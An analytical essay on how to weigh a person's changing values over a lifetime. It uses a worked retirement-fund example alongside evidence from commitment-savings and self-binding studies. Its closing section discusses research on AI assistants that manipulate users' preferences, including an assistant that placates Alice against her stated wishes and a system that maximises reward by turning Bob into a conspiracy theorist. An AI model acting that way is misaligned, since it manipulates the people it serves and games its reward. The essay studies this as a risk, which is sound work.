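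Burri (2022) reverses the case in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernanda now wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but she knows she would rather give the money to charity once retired. Weighting her selves by how close their values are to her present ones favours the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better, and nothing in Pettigrew's theory rules this out. She objects more broadly that the theory leaves the weights so open that people can seldom use it to decide what to do, though she doubts that decision theory can do much better. David Strohmaier, another reviewer of Pettigrew's book, suggests that readers may want more than its three pages on higher-order utilities, which might have supplied some guidance.

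Equal weights would fill this gap with a definite answer. Weighting stages by their closeness to the present self would make the weights depend on which stage is present again, so Mara's delegate would go back to changing course as she ages.

### A fixed answer for Mara

With equal weights, the value of the studio minus that of the pension is (6 − 2 − 6) / 3, or −0.67, so the delegate chooses the pension. The figure is the same whether Mara is A, B or C, so the choice never reverses. A delegate that starts with the pension never pays to leave it, so the money pump fails too. Pettigrew thinks equal weights are the only principled way to fix the weights for life, but he sees no need to fix them because he rejects Ahmed's inference from being exploitable to being irrational.

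Errors in the scores could reverse this answer. A's +6 and C's −6 cancel out, so B decides the result despite having the mildest preference. If the delegate has set B's score more than 2 units too low, equal weighting actually favours the studio. It also favours the studio if A's feelings are twice as strong as recorded, because the figure then becomes +1.33.

Someone who still thinks that connectedness matters could use every stage as the anchor in turn and average the results. The weight of stage j is then its average weight from all n anchors:

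W(j) = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(i,j)

For Mara, this rule gives A and C weights of 0.32 each and B a weight of 0.36. The weighted difference is −0.73, and the delegate again chooses the pension at every time. B gets the most weight because it is closely connected to both A and C, so the rule tends to favour middle age in anyone who changes steadily.

That is a small bias, but the rule makes little use of connectedness in return. Suppose B were a decade in a cult, with a connectedness of 0.1 to both A and C, while A and C had a connectedness of 0.5 to each other. B would still get a weight of 0.32, against 0.34 each for A and C. When B is the anchor, she gives herself 83% of the weight, which makes up for nearly everything she loses when A and C are the anchors.

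### How many stages does Mara have?

Fixed weights stop the answer from changing as Mara ages, but it can still change with the list of stages. Suppose the delegate treats A's twenties and thirties as two separate stages, each of which prefers the studio by 6. The average becomes (6 + 6 − 2 − 6) / 4, or +1. Or suppose Mara will return to painting very late in life, and this stage, D, will prefer the studio by 4. Adding D to the original three stages gives an average of +0.5.

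| How the delegate counts | Studio minus pension | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally | −0.67 | pension |
| A's years as two stages | +1.00 | studio |
| A's years as two fully connected stages, averaging over anchors | +1.31 | studio |
| A, B, C and D equally | +0.50 | studio |
| A, B and C by years lived (20, 25 and 20) | −0.77 | pension |

The effect of splitting A is harder to defend, since nothing in Mara's life has changed. An adviser who earns commission on studios could get one chosen just by convincing the delegate that turning thirty starts a new stage. Averaging over anchors makes the problem slightly worse, because each half of A now serves as an anchor and gives weight to the other half.

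One reply is that a stage lasts as long as its values do, so A's twenties and thirties are a single stage if she wants the same things throughout. But what people want changes over twenty years. A might want the studio for painting at twenty-five and for sculpture at thirty-five, and someone has to decide whether that is a new stage. This definition also gives more weight to periods when a person's values change often. A woman who takes up five philosophies in her twenties and then holds to one for fifty years would have five votes for her twenties and one for the rest of her life.

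Weighting each stage by its duration solves this problem. If A lasts from twenty to forty, B until sixty-five and C until eighty-five, the result is −0.77 however the delegate divides A's twenty years. But Mara's life expectancy now affects what she should do with the fund. With the other figures unchanged, the delegate should buy the studio if C will last less than about eleven years and eight months. The delegate must also decide which years count. A decade in a coma presumably doesn't count, and it's hard to say whether childhood should.

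Adding D is different, because if Mara really will spend her last years wanting to paint, the delegate has learned something about her life and may be right to change its answer. If stages are weighted by years lived, D would have to last more than twelve and a half years to change the answer. But the delegate must decide while Mara is young, when D is little more than a guess.

### Adding up or averaging

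If every option leaves Mara with the same stages, the delegate can either add up their preferences or average them, because the two results always have the same sign. The methods can disagree if she may not live to see every stage. The sum for A and B is +4 and the average is +2. Including C changes the sum to −2 and the average to −0.67. A delegate that adds should buy the studio if the chance of Mara reaching C is below 67%, while one that averages should buy it if the chance is below 75%. If her doctors put the chance at 70%, averaging favors buying and adding does not, so the delegate has to pick a method.

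The difference between adding and averaging is starker when a choice affects how long Mara lives. Suppose she rates her first two stages at 8 and 6, and surgery would give her a third, which she would rate at 4. She would enjoy those extra years, but they would lower her average from 7 to 6, so averaging counts against the surgery, which is very hard to believe. Adding favors the surgery, since the total rises from 14 to 18. But adding also favors replacing the two good stages with fifty drab ones that she rates at 0.3 each, because those total 15 rather than 14.

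To add, the delegate also needs a zero point, a level below which a stage makes her life worse. Knowing how much C prefers a pension to a studio doesn't give her one. Pettigrew's weights add up to 1 within each outcome, so his theory averages, and with equal weights it would recommend against the surgery.

David Velleman would reject both methods as measures of how well a life goes. In *Well-Being and Time*, he denies that the value of a life equals the sum of the well-being at each moment. A life that goes from misery to contentment may well be better than one that goes from contentment to misery, even if both contain the same total well-being. If so, a delegate can't judge Mara's life by treating its stages as interchangeable voters, because their order matters too.

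### One adoption, described twice

Matthias Hild raised a technical objection to averaging people's utilities in this way, and Pettigrew shows how it applies to one person's selves. His example, shortened below, is the decision to adopt a child.

A man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Not adopting is worth 1 to him at every stage. He thinks she is equally likely to turn out an introvert or an extrovert, and adopting her is now worth 2 to him either way. But he expects that as a father he will convince himself, without good evidence, that she is 75% likely to be an introvert. He will then value having an introverted daughter at 6 and an extroverted one at −10, so the adoption will be worth (0.75 × 6) − (0.25 × 10) = 2 to him.

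If the man describes the outcome as "I adopt Sophie", both stages value it at 2, so their average is also 2 and he should adopt. Now suppose he describes the two possibilities separately. If Sophie is an introvert, the average of the two stages' utilities is (2 + 6) / 2, or 4. If she is an extrovert, it is (2 − 10) / 2, or −4. The theory uses his present probabilities, which are 50% each, so adopting is worth 0 and he should not adopt.

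Pettigrew's version has three stages and eight possible outcomes, and he also arrives at 2 and 0. But the probabilities in his 2018 draft don't fit the story. They give a one-in-three chance to outcomes in which the father, after ten years, is certain but wrong about Sophie's temperament, even though he is supposed to have learned it by responding correctly to evidence. If we correct the probabilities, adopting is worth 2 under both descriptions. The conflict arises only if the present stage has reason to distrust a later stage's beliefs, as it does with the father in the shortened version. This limits the objection, though many people expect to become biased about their own children.

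Pettigrew replies that outcomes should include every detail that any past, present or future self cares about. Further detail then makes no difference to anyone's utilities, so the answer stops changing. The father cares about Sophie's temperament, so the correct figure is 0 and the man should not adopt.

This is a good reply because it combines the stages' reasons as well as their verdicts. Both stages favour adoption, but the father favours it because of a belief that the present man considers unfounded. However, a delegate following this approach would have to anticipate everything that any stage of Mara will ever care about, and would sometimes have to reject an option that every stage prefers.

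### The would-be poet and the would-be train driver

If all stages count equally, past stages count as much as the present one. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Richard Hare imagined a classics graduate who wanted to be an engine driver as a boy and is unexpectedly offered such a job. Few people think the graduate should give his boyhood ambition any weight. Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision even partly on what he wanted ten years ago. As Viganò (2023) explains in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Krister Bykvist allows past preferences to count only if present ones sustain them. On that view, past preferences can never override present ones.

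Leaving out past stages would bring back reversals. In the version of Mara's life that includes D, all four stages lie in her present or future when she is A, and their average favours the studio by 0.5. When she is B and A no longer counts, the average of the other three favours the pension by 1.33. So a rule meant to give the same answer at every time has to keep counting A's wishes after Mara has lost them.

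Pettigrew argues that some past preferences deserve weight, but he doesn't rely on the best-known kind of example, such as the case of Bill. Bill, a proud atheist all his life, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his earlier values still count. Pettigrew suspects that Bill hasn't changed his values and that terror is tempting him to act against them. If so, his present values are enough to explain why he shouldn't call the priest.

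Pettigrew starts his own argument with Roshni, whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni leans slightly against going. Pettigrew argues that she could reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance, and that she may even be obliged to give it some weight. He draws the same conclusion about Blandine, who abandoned music for physics. Her earlier selves stayed in to study instead of going out with friends, and without their efforts she wouldn't have her university place. Her earlier wish to join a band therefore has some claim on her now.

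This is a persuasive argument against ignoring the past altogether, but it doesn't support equal weights, because the earlier self's claim depends on what she did. Pettigrew says the claim grows with the size of the sacrifice and disappears if the benefit was unjust. A past self who squandered her money would have no such claim, but equal weights would give her the same share as one who saved.

His definition of a sacrifice also has an odd result for Mara. He wants to stop people from using favours to put others in their debt, so he counts an act as an investment, not a sacrifice, if the person intends something that would repay her. The grandmother's efforts count only if she meant Roshni to be free to choose. Similarly, if A saved so that Mara would have options later, she made a sacrifice, and B owes her wishes some weight. But if A saved because she wanted a studio, she made an investment,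 and B owes her nothing on this ground, even though A is the stage that worked hardest for the studio.

### Living by the values of strangers

Pettigrew's objection to equal weights is that people become alienated from choices based on the values of stages they don't recognise. He adapts it from a similar complaint about utilitarianism that Railton discussed.

Defenders of utilitarianism reply that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view. Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family for Tahiti because painting matters more to him, and many readers find this self-indulgent. Pettigrew thinks the reply fails for choices about one's own life, because he sees nothing immoral or confused about making them from one's current standpoint.

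This objection needs more argument if Parfit was right that great imprudence can be immoral. If C will go hungry because of the studio, A's complaint that C's values feel alien to her sounds much like Gauguin's. In a later summary of his theory, Pettigrew also says that we have something like a moral duty to our other selves. The objection is much stronger when less is at stake. If C would only have fewer holidays, it's hard to see why A should run her life by C's tastes.

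A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2007) also defends the neutral view, by separating preferences from feelings. Someone can be excited the night before a show without ever regretting the excitement, but she would later regret choosing a small pleasure soon over a greater one later. Neutrality rules out only that choice, so A can feel as attached to her present life as she likes. This answers people who think neutrality would make them cold, but it doesn't help A much, because she objects to the choice neutrality requires.

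The economist Tyler Cowen suggests in *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that neutrality should govern impersonal judgments about welfare but not necessarily an individual's own decisions. A delegate falls somewhere between these two cases. It has no youth or old age of its own, so it can weigh Mara's stages equally without feeling estranged. But Mara has to live with its decisions, and she may find them as alien as if she had forced herself to make them.

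### Outvoted by people who aren't there

In the original example, the delegate keeps the pension at every stage, so it overrides only A. She prefers the studio by a margin of 6, but B and C, two people who don't exist yet, outvote her. As before, this isn't paternalism in the plain sense, but it also differs from losing an ordinary vote because A can't argue or bargain with B and C. The delegate also casts their votes for them, using its own forecasts, which it can slant.

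Someone could argue that A still governs herself, because the voters are all stages of her. But if autonomy belongs to each stage and not to the whole person, a possibility that also arose with Margo, then A's present stage has lost control of her money to her other stages. Pettigrew observes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

Viganò shows that selves can have equal standing without having equal votes. She holds that a self's place in time makes no difference to its moral worth, and concludes that each self has an equal right to pursue its own principles. The present self must therefore protect what any later self would need to do so, such as health, education and an adequate income. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career as long as she also gets an education that would let her change course. By this standard, A may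 buy the studio if C will still have enough to live on, however strongly C would prefer a pension. This standard fits the earlier distinction between hunger and fewer holidays much better than an average does, though someone would still have to decide how much income is adequate.

Equal counting can also override a later stage for an even smaller expected gain. Suppose the fund is in the studio, Mara is now C, and the delegate thinks there is a 60% chance that she will live to become D. If D is counted, the studio is ahead by 0.5 on average, and if D is not, the pension is ahead by 0.67. The studio's expected lead is therefore 0.03, so the delegate keeps the fund there. C, the only stage now alive, prefers the pension by 6, but the delegate refuses her because of A, who is long gone, and D, who has a 40% chance of never existing.

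## What goes wrong if a policy is chosen once and then kept?

Under equal counting, the delegate must recalculate whenever its forecast of Mara's later life changes. Mara could avoid this by choosing a fixed policy that settles everything in advance from one standpoint.

This resembles letting A, the young Mara who wants the studio, keep authority over a task she began. But in that case A controls only her own task, and B can start another one that concerns the same fund. A single policy covers both tasks, so the delegate has no reason to move the fund back and forth every month at a cost of 12 units a year. A can also use the policy to give up control. She might write that the delegate should keep the fund for the studio but let the present stage decide about medical treatment, or that B may redirect the fund if B has a child. If B then redirects it, the delegate is still following the policy.

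### Five minutes on social media

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described people who make the plan that looks best today and then predictably abandon it. Someone who foresees this can choose only among plans they will carry out. This is the sophisticated choice that stopped A from paying for a studio B would undo. Or they can precommit, making it hard or impossible to change course, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast.

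Pettigrew's example of a social-media break shows the drawback of each approach. At 1pm, the person wants to spend five minutes online. By 1.05pm, once logged on, they want thirty, and at 1.31pm they regret the half hour. Their preferences change only if they log on, so logging on creates the preference that ruins the plan.

A sophisticated person predicts that they would spend half an hour online, so they stay offline, which is their second choice. They could do better by installing an app at 12.59pm that logs them off after five minutes. They would then get the outcome they most want, minus the expense or trouble of the app. Someone who could resolve at 1pm to log off at 1.05pm, and then do it, would get the same five minutes without that expense or trouble.

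The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this last approach, resolute choice, in 1990. The hard part is explaining why a resolute person should log off at 1.05pm, when she wants to stay and nothing is stopping her. This question doesn't arise with the app, because the app removes the choice.

As Pettigrew describes it, another philosopher, David Gauthier, held that you should adopt a plan that you will consider best at all times, if there is one, and then stick to it. There is no such plan here, because five minutes is best at 1pm and thirty is best at 1.05pm. A weaker form of Gauthier's condition requires only that, at each later time, you expect to do better by continuing with the plan than if you had never adopted it. At 1.05pm, five minutes online still looks better than none, so if the person would otherwise have stayed offline, the plan passes and they have a reason to log off. If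 they would otherwise have spent the full half hour online, the plan fails, because at 1.05pm they prefer the half hour. Oddly, this gives a reason to keep the resolution only to people with enough foresight to have avoided the problem anyway.

Mara's studio plan fails even the weaker condition. Without a plan, a sophisticated A would leave the fund in the pension, and B would be 1.50 better off than she is with a studio she has to keep. This seems right, because the person online at 1.05pm has at least gained something from the plan, while B has gained nothing from A's.

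### A deal that every stage prefers

A policy can do better for Mara if it covers more than the fund. Suppose the flat next to her sister's is for sale while Mara is young, and living there instead of in the city centre would be worth −4 to A, +2 to B and +8 to C. From A's anchor, the move loses 0.82, so she won't choose it alone. But she might agree to a policy that combines the move with the studio. The table includes the fee of 0.5 for each change to the fund.

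| Course of events | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the city and keep the pension | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move, switch to the studio and keep it | +0.91 | +0.50 | +0.91 |
| Move, switch to the studio, then switch back | −1.82 | +1.00 | +3.82 |

All three stages do better under this policy than with no policy. B would do better still by keeping the flat and switching the fund back to the pension, but if A expects that, she won't move, and every stage ends up with 0. B is better off than if A had never adopted the policy, which gives her a reason to keep it that she didn't have when it covered only the studio.

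This is probably the best case for a fixed policy, and it would be hard to match with separate tasks that have separate originators. But it depends on some luck, because the stages have to care most about different things. B's gain is also fragile. By her own preferences alone she loses the fee, and she comes out ahead only because she gives weight to A and C. If several deals would benefit everyone, A and C will probably prefer different ones, so someone still has to choose among them.

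### Why changing values are harder than changing information

Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also fixes a policy in advance. In its best-known test case, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor gives you £10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid £100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the £100. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth £4,950 on average, so the theory recommends paying. People dispute this, but the person who pays wanted money before the toss and still wants it afterwards. Only her information has changed, so she can still see the earlier calculation as being about her own goals. Mara may have learned nothing new about studios or pensions when she becomes B, but A's calculation was correct by values that B no longer holds.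 A could treat "I might turn out to be B" as another uncertainty to plan around, but she would then have to decide how likely that is and how to compare B's utilities with her own, which is the problem of stage weights again.

### Whose standpoint should the policy come from?

If Mara is to choose only once, the result depends on where she stands when she does it. Each of the other four rules corresponds to a way of choosing a policy:

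| Who chooses the policy | Studio minus pension | Policy | Rule that gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.24 | studio | originating stage, for A's task |
| An idealized Mara, starting from A | +0.91 | studio | idealized stage |
| Mara, not knowing which stage she is | −0.67 | pension | time-neutral aggregation |
| Each stage in turn, replacing the last policy | +2.24, then −1.00, then −3.41 | studio, then pension | present stage |

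Choosing in ignorance seems the fairest of these. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging social arrangements as if we had an equal chance of being anyone they affect. If Mara had an equal chance of being A, B or C, she couldn't favour her own stage, and she would choose the pension.

But she would still need to know which stages to include and how likely she was to be each one, and those same choices could change the answer under equal counting. She would also need an attitude to risk. If Mara were cautious, she might choose the policy whose largest loss to any one stage is smallest. But C loses 6 under the studio and A loses 6 under the pension, so being cautious would not help her choose between them.

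It is hard to justify one standpoint without relying on another rule. A comes first, which gives her the opportunity to write a policy but not the right to impose it. Experience would favour C, who knows how all three stages turned out, but she arrives too late to choose what A does. Agreement is more promising, because if a policy looks better from every standpoint, nobody has to decide which standpoint to privilege. All three stages would ban paying two fees to end up with the same pension, and all three would accept the deal with the flat if it were the only one available. But they disagree on the original question of the studio or the pension, so choosing once doesn't settle which answer Mara should keep.

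### Selling the lock and then the key

Once the studio policy is in force, the delegate never reverses it. It refuses B's request to switch back, so the trader who profited from Mara's change of mind can't collect a second fee. But Mara's preferences still change, and her later stages would pay to move the fund to the pension. B would pay up to 1.00 in total, and C would pay up to 3.41. A pension policy has the same problem earlier in her life, when A would pay up to 2.24 to get out of it.

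Nobody pays if the policy is impossible to escape. If escape is possible, a seller can profit twice, first by selling A a commitment to the studio and years later by selling C a way out. Including the provider's fees, A will pay up to 2.24 for a studio she believes is permanent, and C will pay up to 3.41 to undo it. Mara could end up with the pension she started with and be almost 5.65 units worse off, compared with a loss of 1.00 in the original money pump. The seller could also offer B a way out, but would earn more by waiting for C.

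A wouldn't buy the lock if she knew about the key, so the scheme depends on hiding it from her, which may not be difficult. If the delegate makes an exception for anyone with a sad enough story, it is already a kind of key, and A may not find this out when she writes her policy. A stricter delegate protects Mara better from the seller but leaves C worse off if the policy was a mistake.

Under the studio policy, the delegate overrides B throughout middle age and then C for the rest of her life. The social-media app also overrides someone, but only until 1.31pm, when they are glad it did, whereas C never becomes glad about the studio. Pettigrew notes that many philosophers think you reduce people's autonomy when you take away options, especially ones they would have chosen. The app takes away options for the person's own good, so it is at least mildly paternalistic. The studio policy takes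 them away from C for A's sake, so C can't console herself that it was meant to help her.

### Values nobody planned for

So far, A has known what the later stages will want. Suppose instead that B adopts a disabled child and wants to spend the fund on his care, but A's policy mentions only a studio and a pension. The delegate could follow the wording and build the studio. It could ask what A would have written if she had thought of this, which means constructing an idealized version of her. Or it could ask B, which lets the present stage set the weights. The delegate therefore needs another rule to fill the gaps in this one.

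A could fill the gaps with a clause that lets later stages decide whenever they care about something she couldn't have imagined. But B could then use the clause to get her pension, by claiming that A never really imagined how much security would matter to her. A narrower clause might not cover the child. A longer list would help only up to a point. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences such as becoming a parent transformative because they change a person's core values. A can list parenthood and still have little idea what it would be worth to her.

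Even a policy chosen with perfect foresight would need some authority over the people who have to live under it, which is Pettigrew's worry about the dead hand of the past. Thomas Hobbes made the related point in the seventeenth century that someone bound only to himself isn't bound, because whoever can bind can also release. If B is the same person as A, then, she can release herself from A's policy, and if she is a different person, it's unclear how A could have bound her.

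The deal with the flat suggests a partial answer. If A gave up the city centre and B now enjoys living next to her sister, B has accepted a benefit that A provided on certain terms. It would be unfair of B to keep the flat and cancel the studio, whether or not she counts as the same person as A. So B has some obligation to follow A's policy, but only because A gave something up in exchange. If the policy covers only the studio, A has given B nothing in return, and B has no such obligation.

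### Who signs up to be bound?

Experiments with savings accounts show how ordinary people use commitments like these. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports one run with a rural bank in the Philippines. The researchers surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients, whom they had already divided at random into three groups. The bank offered one group an account that locked deposits until the client reached a date or savings goal of their choice. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its only attraction was the lock. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted.

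The bank also sold locked savings boxes for a small fee and kept the keys, and 167 of the 202 clients bought one. Ashraf and colleagues note that the box was easy to break. They also note that a client whose account was locked until it reached a target could borrow the missing amount for five minutes, perhaps from a moneylender, and then withdraw everything. They found no sign that anyone did this, but it shows how easily people could start selling ways around the lock.

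The contract allowed early withdrawals if the client could document a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. These are all changes in circumstances. Clients could not withdraw money just because they no longer cared about what they had been saving for, and a bank would find it hard to allow that without making the lock useless.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a later trial, also in the Philippines, with 913 people on low incomes. Half were offered a stricter account, which required regular deposits of a fixed size and had clients choose in advance what penalty they would pay for failing. A quarter were offered an account that only restricted withdrawals, and the rest were offered neither. Uptake was 27% for the stricter account and 42% for the other. People whose answers suggested that they had a self-control problem and knew it were less likely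 to take the stricter account. So willingness to sign up doesn't show that a person has judged the commitment well.

Some people with bipolar disorder want a much more serious form of commitment. In a self-binding directive, a person instructs clinicians to overrule her if she refuses treatment during a future severe episode. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of a UK charity. Of the 932 people with a self-reported diagnosis who completed the survey, 565 answered an open question about the directives, and 463 of those (82%) favoured them. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and people may approve of a directive without being willing to sign one. Still, the directives drew far more support than the savings accounts did.

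Their reasons matter more for Mara than the percentage does. Of the 463 supporters, 411 described a definite shift to distorted thinking when they are ill. They were asking doctors to protect them while they can't judge well, and they expect to recover. B's judgement is fine and she will go on wanting a pension, so their support for self-binding is only a weak reason for A to bind her.

### Does binding change what people do?

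After twelve months, balances in the group assigned to the locked account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of clients the bank had left alone, a difference of about 80% of starting savings. This average includes everyone in the group, whether or not they opened the account. But the estimate was imprecise and not clearly different from the result for the third group, whom bank staff had visited only to encourage saving. Ashraf and colleagues found a clearer difference in how many people saved more at all. Clients assigned to the locked account were 10 percentage points more likely than those left alone to have increased their balances, and about 6 points more likely than those who got only encouragement. The lock therefore probably helped, but the trial doesn't show precisely how much.

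John found larger gains over a shorter period. Offering people the stricter account raised their savings at the bank by 429 pesos by the date they had set for their goal, about 130 days later on average. Offering the withdrawal limit raised them by 148 pesos over the same period. But 55% of the people who opened the stricter account failed to keep up their deposits and paid the penalty, typically about a day's wage. Of the 63 who failed, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit, so they had gained almost nothing before they paid.

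Bad luck doesn't seem to explain this. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week, spread over the whole period, but most failures came at the start. John suggests that people underestimated how strong a commitment they needed. Four in five had chosen the smallest penalty allowed. In other trials she compared, often fewer than half of those who signed up followed through. In one, smokers agreed to lose their savings if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who accepted it failed the test and lost their money.

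This is discouraging for anyone who writes a policy for life. These savers had to predict how they would feel about small deposits over a few months, and more than half got it wrong. A has to predict how strongly C will want a pension decades from now. If A makes the lock too weak, Mara pays for it and gets nothing, but if the lock holds and A has misjudged what C will want, C can't get out.

There is less direct evidence on the effects of self-binding directives. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, cite systematic reviews in which advance choice documents reduced psychiatric detentions by up to 25%. People write these documents while well to record how they want clinicians to treat them. A person can write one without asking anyone to overrule a later refusal, so the benefit may come mostly from better planning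 rather than from binding. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles to collect reasons for and against the directives, but did not measure outcomes.

Recent digital tools use much weaker commitments. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) built three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos in *SwitchTube* and had 46 people use each for a week. One version opened with recommendations, one opened with a search bar and hid recommendations by default, and one let people switch between the two at any time. Users spent a median of 117 minutes a week in the recommendations version, 145 in the search version and 107 in the switchable one. They rated how well their use fitted their personal goals on a seven-point scale, and the median ratings were 4.3, 4.8 and 5.3 respectively.

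This is only weak evidence that people do best with a commitment they can drop at any moment. Everyone used the switchable version last, after a week of practice with each of the others, and its small lead over the search version on goals could be chance. The app's recommendations also weren't personalised, so it offered less temptation than YouTube does. Lukoff and colleagues think the switchable version worked because it kept distractions out of sight at the start. If so, it prevented the 1.05pm preference from arising, and a delegate can't easily do the same for the preferences that come with middle age.

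An AI assistant can also remind people of a plan without enforcing it. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested one that asks users what they mean to do, watches the screen and sends a polite notification when they seem to drift. Twenty-two people used it for a week and spent another week with a simpler program that repeated their stated intention every 25 minutes. A language model classified 10.4% of their activity as off-task with the assistant and 16.6% with the simpler program. The assistant used the same scoring method to decide when to notify them, so users may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer. Their own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions differed less, at 4.44 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.23 with the simpler program.

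In earlier interviews for the same project, one person described turning off a website blocker to study on YouTube, then getting distracted and wasting even more time. The blocker couldn't distinguish studying from the browsing it was meant to prevent. A delegate that rigidly follows one policy for a person's whole life could easily make the same mistake, with much more at stake.

### Are people glad of it afterwards?

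A commitment can change what people do and still leave them wishing they had never made it. In the first savings trial, 110 of the accounts with a fixed end date matured within the year, and the owners of 109 left their money in. Some may have approved of the commitment, but many may simply not have bothered to collect the money, since half of all the locked accounts held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, or about $2. The six people who reached a target amount all opened another locked account, even though some could have earned more interest elsewhere. Their choice is better evidence of satisfaction, though the sample is very small.

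John offered clients a second round, and two thirds of those who had completed their savings plan signed up. Of everyone who had opened the stricter account, including those who failed, 46% signed up. Signing up again is only an indirect measure of regret, because someone might be glad they tried once but not want to repeat it, or regret the penalty but still hope to do better next time.

The YouTube experiment came closest to asking the person at 1.31pm, because the questions appeared when people left the app. Lukoff and colleagues asked whether users felt in control and satisfied, and whether their viewing fitted their goals, but not whether they regretted it. The questions also came within a minute or so, which may be too soon for people to feel regret.

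The person to ask about a self-binding directive is someone whom doctors treated against her protests and who has since recovered. Support from people imagining a future episode can't replace her answer. Small interview studies can describe such experiences but can't show how common regret is. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), for example, draws on 17 interviews in Germany with people who have bipolar disorder, family members and professionals, and on a focus group of five researchers. Asking after recovery also favors the earlier stage, because the person who answers has returned to the values she held when she signed. By contrast, if someone asks C about the studio policy, A won't be there to approve of it.

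## What changes when the delegate can alter the person it serves?

So far we have assumed that Mara would become B and then C whatever her delegate did, so the delegate only had to decide how much each stage counted. But a delegate that talks to Mara every day for thirty years may influence which later stages come about. It could then settle a conflict between her stages by changing one of them.

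Suppose the delegate keeps showing the young Mara true stories about artists who ended up poor, until A dislikes the studio as much as C does. The studio's score minus the pension's is then −6 for A, −2 for B and −6 for C, so the pension wins from every anchor. Another delegate could steer Mara into painting classes all her life, so that B and C come to prefer the studio by 4 each and the studio wins from every anchor. Once Mara has changed, both delegates pass the three tests, because neither faces a reversal, pays a needless fee or has to override anyone, even though one chooses the pension and the other the studio.

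A delegate can alter the person it serves without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she goes on eating fast food and ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified.

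### Preferences the system can change

AI researchers often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, a system acts, the situation changes, and the system receives a reward. The reward function, which fixes how much each step earns, normally stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and let the system's own actions change it. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

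- a set S of situations outside the person
- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in
- a set of actions open to the system
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the chance that action a, taken in situation s and cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state, which is how a person in state θ would rate that step

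A person in any cognitive state can rate every step, including steps that happen while they are in a different state, just as A has a view about what happens to C. A cognitive state includes moods and beliefs as well as values, so it may be much briefer than a stage.

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the person's ratings in every state they could reach. Mara's fund is ambiguous in this sense. Programmers could treat her cognitive state as part of the ordinary situation and go back to a single reward function, but they would still have to decide whose ratings that function represents.

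In the model, a policy influences the person if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences her, even if the system isn't aiming to.

This analysis is theoretical, and its invented examples prove that an objective can go wrong, not that it often does. Some later papers raise the same concern. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which a fixed reward model led to problems such as goal drift once preferences had shifted. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that AI systems should treat values as changing over the long term without mistaking every compromise for a change. For example, an employee who still values honesty may withhold something from a client during a negotiation because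 her manager tells her to. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test a method.

There is some evidence that software can influence people on a large scale. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. But a change in the mood of someone's posts is very different from a change in their values.

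### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. The natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob rates it at +100. The table's reward of 10 for doing nothing in the natural state comes from a mathematically identical example in the same paper.

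The system maximises real-time reward, which is the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at the time.

| Steps planned | Do nothing throughout | Show theories at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The natural Bob objects as strongly as the converted Bob approves, but his objection counts only once, because after the first step he isn't there to repeat it. If he objected more strongly, the system would only need to plan further ahead for conversion to be its best policy. Thirteen steps would be enough even if he rated the first step at −1,000.

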